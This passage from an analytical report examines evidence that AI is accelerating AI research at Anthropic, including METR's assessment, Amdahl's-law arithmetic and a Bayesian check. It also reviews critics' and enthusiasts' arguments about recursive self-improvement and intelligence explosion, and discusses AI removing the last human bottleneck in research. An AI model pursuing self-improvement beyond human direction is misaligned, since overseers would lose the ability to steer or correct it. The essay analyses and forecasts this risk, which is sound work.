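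Later in September, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Leading a piece of work doesn't mean doing it alone, so the percentage depends on how much human help the company allows, as well as how it divides research into pieces. It therefore isn't comparable with the 80% of code or with OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays.

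Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the forecast as consistent with other evidence in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But the forecast assumes that the remaining work will be about as easy to automate as the work Claude already leads. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

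### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

According to Anthropic, its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason is that speeding up part of a process leaves the rest as slow as before. Computer scientists call the resulting limit Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

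1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. The team spends 80 days writing code, setting up experiments and tabulating results, and 20 days choosing what to try and waiting for a large training run. If agents do the first group of tasks ten times faster, those tasks take 8 days instead of 80. The choosing and waiting still take 20 days, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster.

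Making the agents even faster would now help little. If they did their part 100 times faster instead of ten, the project would still take 20.8 days. Halving the time spent on choosing and waiting would shorten the project more, from 28 days to 18.

Anthropic's engineers already produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. Claude now also checks proposed changes, and the company estimates that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website.

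Computing power is another limit. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown considerably, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

The 100-day example is too pessimistic in one respect. It assumes that the team does the same work as before, but people do more of something when it takes less time. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), one Anthropic researcher said that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. The extra experiments are worth something, but probably less than the ones people ran even when implementation was slower.

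Kwa (2026), who helped develop METR's time horizons, used several economic models to estimate what eight times as much code implies for a researcher's effective output. In every model, coding agents alone more than doubled that output, provided that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If agents write wordier code than people do, the true gain is smaller. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

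Researchers' own estimates are higher. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses one reading of the claim, in which AI would have to be as useful as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed, including in meetings. It calls this very unlikely.

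METR had already criticized an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used as evidence that its models could not automate research. METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". These faults don't show whether the models could automate research, and METR still agreed that the risk from the models was very low.

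### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but METR didn't ask to try them. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI for the analysis.

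Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the details could help other developers speed up. METR was free to disclose the redactions and list what was missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers who saw it might have disagreed about what it meant.

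The public therefore has to rely heavily on METR's judgment. METR had sole control over its methods and conclusions, which is a reason to trust it. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. But METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. Midway through the study, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable.

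Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain about this multiple and would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3.

The public part of the evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. Bot Mutiny reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

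That interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. A ratio of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, and METR judged that most of the alternative assumptions about task difficulty fit the data about equally well.

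When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. Anthropic's later progress would also look faster if the company had a slow period before late 2025.

The scores of newer, unreleased models make a lasting change in pace look more plausible. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could conclude that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at the old rate. The public evidence alone makes a good case for some acceleration and a weaker one for a full doubling of the pace. The rest of METR's case depends on evidence that Anthropic removed.

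METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one employee named hiring as probably the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If the contributions add up and progress is twice as fast as before, AI supplies 0.8 of the additional 1.0, and the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR stressed that the 80% was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own staff had not agreed on the figure.

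Staff reported a much larger effect on their own work. In informal emoji polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but by Amdahl's law the estimate is compatible with a doubling of the overall pace of research. If AI made 55% of the research process 12 times faster and didn't affect the other 45%, the whole process would go about twice as fast.

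Anthropic's public statements were slightly more modest than its private ones. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In a private version of the same report, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, according to Brinsa. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

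### Progress with people still in charge

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, but researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life", early indications that it might soon be able to. The acceleration METR estimated therefore happened while people were still directing the work, so AI can speed up the development of its successors without being able to do it alone.

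Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration that doesn't require AI to work alone, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI has to be a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. She may be right, but METR measured the doubling against a period that could have been unusually slow for Anthropic, and a faster baseline would make the threshold harder to reach.

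In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR's evidence is strongest for tasks with clear answers, and the question of what to work on rarely has one. Anthropic acknowledges large gaps in Claude's judgment about goals but argues that they may matter less than people expect. It believes that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work.

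If people did 5% of the work and agents did the rest instantly, research would go 20 times faster, even if no AI ever chose a goal. In practice the gain would be smaller, because training runs take time no matter how quickly agents write the code.

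## What early fluency implies about self-improving AI

The sceptical argument at the beginning of this report held that an AI can't improve itself without general intelligence, that understanding language takes the same intelligence, and that machines would acquire language last or never. Language models have refuted the claim that machines can't acquire language, at least for ordinary purposes, and the argument fails without that claim. Its conclusion could still be true for some other reason, and most of the critics who based their case on language have kept their conclusions.

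### Critics who relied on language

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the first well-known critic to build a general case against AI partly on language. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he broadened Bar-Hillel's objection to machine translation, arguing that people work out what an ambiguous sentence means from their situation, without first listing the facts that might matter. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he added that a program made of explicit rules would need more rules for when to apply them, then rules for applying those, and so on without end.

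Dreyfus expected work on such programs to stall, and it largely did. But he was objecting to written rules, which a network that learns from examples doesn't have. In the 1992 edition, he argued that a neural network would generalize as people do only if it shared their needs and desires and had a similar body. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which was released after Dreyfus died in 2017, converse well without any of these, perhaps because the people who wrote their training text had all three.

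Erik Larson, a computer scientist who had worked on hand-coded common sense at the company Cycorp, made language central to *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He argued that understanding language requires abduction, or inferring the most likely cause of something. If the street is wet, it has probably rained, but a car may have hit a fire hydrant, and choosing between these explanations takes broad knowledge of the world. According to a review from the Independent Institute, Larson reasons that computers don't have human-level intelligence because it requires abduction, which nobody knows how to program. Coyne (2022), in *Learn to talk to your AI*, quotes Larson's stronger conclusion that "we are not on a path to artificial general intelligence". *The limits of logic*, a review in The Critic, reports that Larson also used Bar-Hillel's example of the box in the pen. The reviewer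 thought that everyday conversation was probably an insurmountable problem for machines.

The line about what nobody knows how to program is the weak one. Nobody could write out all the rules of English grammar either, yet networks learned to use them. Bar-Hillel made much the same mistake about his encyclopedia.

*Cutting Through the ChatGPT Hype* (Horgan, 2023) reports on a talk from October of that year in which Larson admitted that ChatGPT had surprised him by clearing language hurdles that his book predicted nobody would clear soon. He still thought it was probably a dead end, because it invented causal links between unrelated events and nobody could predict which questions would make it produce nonsense. He also called it almost worthless for current events, since its training text stopped at January 2022. After the talk he mentioned that Microsoft had connected it to a search engine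 the month before, which resolved much of that complaint. His complaint about unpredictable failures has held up better. Such failures matter a good deal for an AI that does research unsupervised, though it can catch some of its mistakes by running its code.

Landgrebe and Smith made the strongest claim of the three. They expanded their 2019 argument that no mathematical model can capture dialogue into a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). Elon Musk had predicted in 2020 that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years. The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) sums up Landgrebe and Smith's reply as "not by 2025, not ever". Smith added that overcoming the barriers would require a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. For Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, the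 reviewer looked for the best book-length case against imminent, world-ending AI and chose this one.

Landgrebe and Smith published *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* a few months before ChatGPT came out. Their second edition (2025) kept the core argument and included a chapter called "Why machines will not master human language". According to the new edition's description, their original arguments already apply to large language models. They hold that human intelligence belongs to a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a form that would run on a computer.

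That may be right about brains, but a machine can do what a person does without modelling the person's brain, just as a chess program can beat a grandmaster without simulating how the grandmaster thinks. A language model approximates the results of human thought, and the approximation only has to be good enough for the job. Landgrebe and Smith can still say that no machine has mastered language completely. Their prediction about 2025 also looks defensible, since most people would deny that any AI had surpassed human intelligence by then. But their "not ever" depends on the argument about modelling, and it would have been hard to predict from that argument how much machines could do with an approximation.

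### Enthusiasts who expected another order

Early fluency didn't fit the expectations of people who believed in self-improving AI either. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) described a "seed AI", designed to improve itself recursively by understanding and modifying itself. Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a painter with no visual cortex, who has to work one pixel at a time. People evolved to see objects and follow conversations, but they have no sense that takes in code directly. Yudkowsky thought that an AI designed with such a sense might program better than people while its general intelligence was still fairly primitive.

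*Milestones for GISAI*, an August 2001 plan for the same design, makes the order more explicit. The AI first rewrites itself in machine code, and the work left for people then starts to look "more like teaching and less like programming". Neither document gives a date for learning to read, and Yudkowsky did think that some general intelligence had to come before serious self-improvement. Still, the AI was to be good with its own code early on and learn much of what people know later.

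Language models instead learned from what people had written, including code with English names and comments, and they program in the same languages and with the same tools as human programmers. DeepMind's AlphaDev, which used no English, is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind, but it improved only short routines.

In the first chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reported the common view that fully human-level language understanding is AI-complete. He wrote that anyone who built an AI that understood language as well as an adult would in all likelihood already have one that could do everything else people can do, or be "but a very short step" from it. This is the usual forecast from AI-completeness. He hedged it, and a defender could say that no chatbot of 2022 understood language as well as an adult. But by any ordinary reading, the step from chatbots that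 could explain a story to machines that can do everything people can do has not been very short.

The other passage comes from a chapter on how quickly an AI might go from human-level ability to far beyond it. Bostrom imagined a distant descendant of the programs of his day that read with a ten-year-old's understanding but at a computer's speed. He thought this level of understanding was probably AI-complete too. Such a system would know less than an adult but think much faster, so it might be about as capable as a person. Within a few weeks it would read everything in the Library of Congress and become at least weakly superintelligent. He called such unread material a "content overhang", a stock of ready-made knowledge that could suddenly make the machine much more capable.

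In *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a 2014 online discussion of the chapter, one participant asked why an AI that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet already, while it was still stupid and learning how to read. That is almost exactly what happened. Language models read huge amounts of text first, and got whatever understanding they have largely by reading it. The Library of Congress has roughly 25 million catalogued books, which at 100,000 words each would come to 2.5 trillion words. By 2024, Meta's Llama-3-70B had learned from about 11 trillion words, mostly from other texts, and it was not superintelligent.

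### What is left of the argument

Fluency doesn't affect the claim that an AI must do AI research to improve itself. The claim that AI research takes general intelligence has weakened, because agents with large gaps in their abilities already do much of the work. People still choose most of what to work on, and making those choices may take more general intelligence.

Language is no longer the obstacle to AI doing AI research, even if understanding it takes general intelligence. If language models do understand language, then they have general intelligence, and the need for it no longer keeps them from doing AI research. If they don't, whatever they are missing hasn't stopped them from writing most of Anthropic's code, and a sceptic needs a new reason to think it will stop them from doing the rest of the work.

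None of this shows that self-improving AI is possible. A bad argument can still have a true conclusion, so the question is how much early fluency should change anyone's mind about that.

### A barrier that fell

One tempting inference is that people called language a barrier, the barrier fell, and so other claims that AI can't do something deserve less trust. Bayes' rule gives a way to check how far this goes. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

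P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / P(E).

Before language models arrived, a hypothetical sceptic thought there was a 60% chance that self-improving AI was impossible. Half of that 60% rested on language and half on other reasons. The sceptic's new evidence is that machines became fluent by 2022. All the probabilities here are invented for illustration.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of fluency by 2022 if true | Probability after |
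|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible because machines can't get language | 30% | 2% | 4% |
| Impossible for some other reason | 30% | 20% | 41% |
| Possible | 40% | 20% | 55% |

The chance in the first row isn't zero because a machine might have become fluent while understanding very little. Multiplying across gives 0.006, 0.06 and 0.08, which add up to 0.146, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The sceptic's probability that self-improving AI is impossible falls from 60% to about 45%, and nearly all the change comes from the first row. Someone whose scepticism had never relied on language would have given that row zero probability to start with, so their estimate wouldn't have changed.

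The other reasons should lose some credit too if they also gave grounds to expect fluency to come late. Suppose a sceptic thinks machines can't be creative because nobody knows how to program creativity. Larson reasons the same way about abduction, and anyone who found this convincing would probably have bet against early fluency as well. If fluency had only a 10% chance under the second hypothesis, the probability of "impossible" would fall to 31% instead of 45%. But an argument that research gets harder as it goes along gives no reason to expect late fluency, so the failure of the language argument shouldn't count against it.

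People may also remember only the barriers that fell. Robots still fold laundry slowly, years after researchers expected them to do better, and nobody cites this in the sceptics' favour. Enthusiasts have a poor record too. If a failed prediction makes Larson's other claims less credible, the order in which abilities arrived should make people a little more doubtful about Yudkowsky's picture of how self-improvement would go.

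### A ceiling near the human level

A sceptic can also argue from early fluency that AI will approach the level of the people it learned from and then slow down. Machines got language early because people had written trillions of words for them to copy. As Mahoney pointed out, a perfect predictor of human text would write as well as people do and make the same mistakes. On this view, progress will slow because nobody has written the text an AI would need to learn superhuman abilities.

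This argument is better than it may seem, because it answers one of Yudkowsky's. He wrote in 2002 that it would be "too much coincidence" for AI to get stuck at exactly the level of human beings, who were just the first species clever enough to wonder about it. That seems right for a machine built from scratch, but it would not be a coincidence if a machine trained on human writing stopped near the human level.

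The argument works only if copying is all the machine does. A model rewarded for correct answers can learn from its own attempts, even when no person has found those answers. An early example was DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 learned the game of Go entirely by playing against itself. It won by 100 games to nil against the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol and had learned partly from human games. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so for years one could doubt that anything similar would happen in an academic subject.

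A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, has largely settled whether language models can do more than copy, since there was no earlier proof to copy. Levent Alpöge found the proof with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

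Another result from the same month is in some ways a clearer counterexample to the ceiling. The exponent of matrix multiplication measures how fast the work grows as the tables of numbers being multiplied get larger. Many researchers expected it to be 2, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), but OpenAI claims that one of its systems proved it is exactly 9/4. If the proof is correct, a model that only reproduced expert opinion would have leaned towards the wrong number.

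These successes were part of a wider pattern. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted to LessWrong in December 2026, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months. The previous record for a whole year was four. Counterexamples, which can sometimes be found just by searching long enough, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

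So training data doesn't impose a general ceiling at the human level. It is harder to say whether AI can also surpass the best people in research judgment, because mathematics has two advantages that AI research mostly lacks.

The first is cheap checking. Suppose a system has one chance in 10,000 of finding a proof on each attempt. After 10,000 independent attempts, it has about a 63% chance of at least one success. Lean can identify a successful proof for very little money, and that proof remains valid if someone extends it. If each attempt is instead an idea for training a better language model, and testing each idea takes a $1,000 experiment, the same search costs $10 million. The search may also pick the wrong idea, because one that helps a small model can fail on a large one, as happened with the method that Anthropic's agents found for supervising stronger models.

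The other advantage is that people had already chosen the problems. Mathematicians had known for more than a century that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving. Alpöge also guided the approach until, in words quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Every problem on djbinder's list was there because people had been writing papers about it. Finding a proof does take some judgment, since most approaches fail and the system has to drop them. This is probably good evidence that AI can learn which approach to try next when it has a fixed goal, but it is much weaker evidence that AI can tell which goals are worth having.

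Anthropic suggests that "research taste" may be just another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny. That could be right, but people have explained many jokes in writing, while researchers seldom write down why they dropped a project, so models have less to learn from. But researchers now do much of their work in conversation with agents, which leaves a record of their decisions and the results. Anthropic has already used such records to test its models' judgment, and a company could presumably train models on them too. Anthropic also allows that more computing power and data may not produce whatever separates a great researcher from a competent one, and that further progress would then require a new kind of model.

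AI might still be able to improve itself even if its ability levelled off at the human level. A reader commenting on Understanding AI points out that models work perhaps hundreds of times faster than people, don't get tired, and can run as millions of copies. An AI as able as a good researcher could therefore do an enormous amount of research. Its copies would have to share the available computers, and a thousand competent researchers can't necessarily do what one brilliant researcher can. But people built the current models, so it would be odd if a much larger supply of human-level ability could not build better ones.

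### Abilities that came one at a time

Early fluency also suggests that AI might improve itself gradually and unevenly, because that is how real systems gained their abilities. They could chat years before they could be trusted with a long programming task, and they were proving famous theorems while people still chose most of the research directions at the companies that built them. Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had all described, at least some of the time, a machine that reaches a certain level and then improves very rapidly. In *Milestones for GISAI*, the rewrite into machine code leads to "essentially the Singularity", meaning an abrupt leap far beyond human intelligence.

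This makes one kind of sudden jump less likely. Bostrom's fast reader improved quickly because it had a whole library left to read, and language models used up that advantage before they were good at much else. The same 2014 participant doubted that there would be much spare hardware either, because anyone trying to build such an AI would already be using all the hardware that helped. That has held up fairly well too, since developers spend billions of dollars on computing power long before they have anything like a fully automated researcher.

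Yudkowsky was right not to expect an AI to have a human balance of skills. He thought it might go from well below people to well above them without spending long at "human-equivalent". He also divided progress toward self-improvement into stages, one of which describes late 2026 rather well. In that stage, the AI has taken over a significant part of the programmers' work, but overall progress still depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity. In the next, the AI makes roughly the same kinds of improvement as people, but less well. Anthropic's agents are perhaps somewhere between the two.

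An AI with uneven abilities can speed up research long before it can do all of it, so acceleration begins earlier and builds more slowly than in the old stories. The parts that people still have to do then hold back the rest. But progress could still speed up a lot in a short time if agents eventually chose research directions as well, because that would remove the last human bottleneck. The order in which abilities arrived is evidence about how fast self-improvement would be and how much warning people are likely to get, but it has very little bearing on whether self-improvement is possible.

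### Objections that never needed language

Some of the best arguments against an intelligence explosion don't mention language. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. He cites economists who found that doubling the density of computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Fluency doesn't answer this argument, because it makes research labour cheaper without making the next idea easier to find. Whether progress speeds up depends on whether the amount of useful research AI can do grows faster than the amount each further improvement requires.

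François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that a mind's abilities depend heavily on its surroundings and culture. He also argued that systems which already improve themselves, such as science, advance at a roughly steady pace because friction grows along with effort. If he is right, we would expect models to become capable by learning from human writing, about as they did, so their fluency is hardly evidence against his view. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled is a stronger challenge, though one year at one company is limited evidence about when friction starts to slow progress.

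Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, points out that machines have long helped to design better machines. Engineers rely on programs for calculations that no person could do, and this has led to continued growth rather than an explosion. He cites Intel, which can be seen as a system of people and computers that keeps improving itself. Fluency doesn't refute this argument, because a language model could turn out to be one more powerful tool in the same process. The comparison would fail if AI also took over the human part of the process, which people have always done at about the same speed.

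The most concrete objection is that computing power is limited. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) collects reactions to Anthropic's report on recursive self-improvement, including that of Matthew Barnett, co-founder of Mechanize, who named "data and compute bottlenecks" as obstacles. None of the doubters it quotes argued that machines can't understand language, which would have been an obvious objection ten years earlier. Anthropic accepts that chip factories, power grids or the connections between chips, rather than intelligence, could limit the pace of progress. It considers a stall unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has levelled off yet. Fluency doesn't remove these limits, since a model that writes well still needs chips and electricity to train its successor, and a new chip factory takes years to build.
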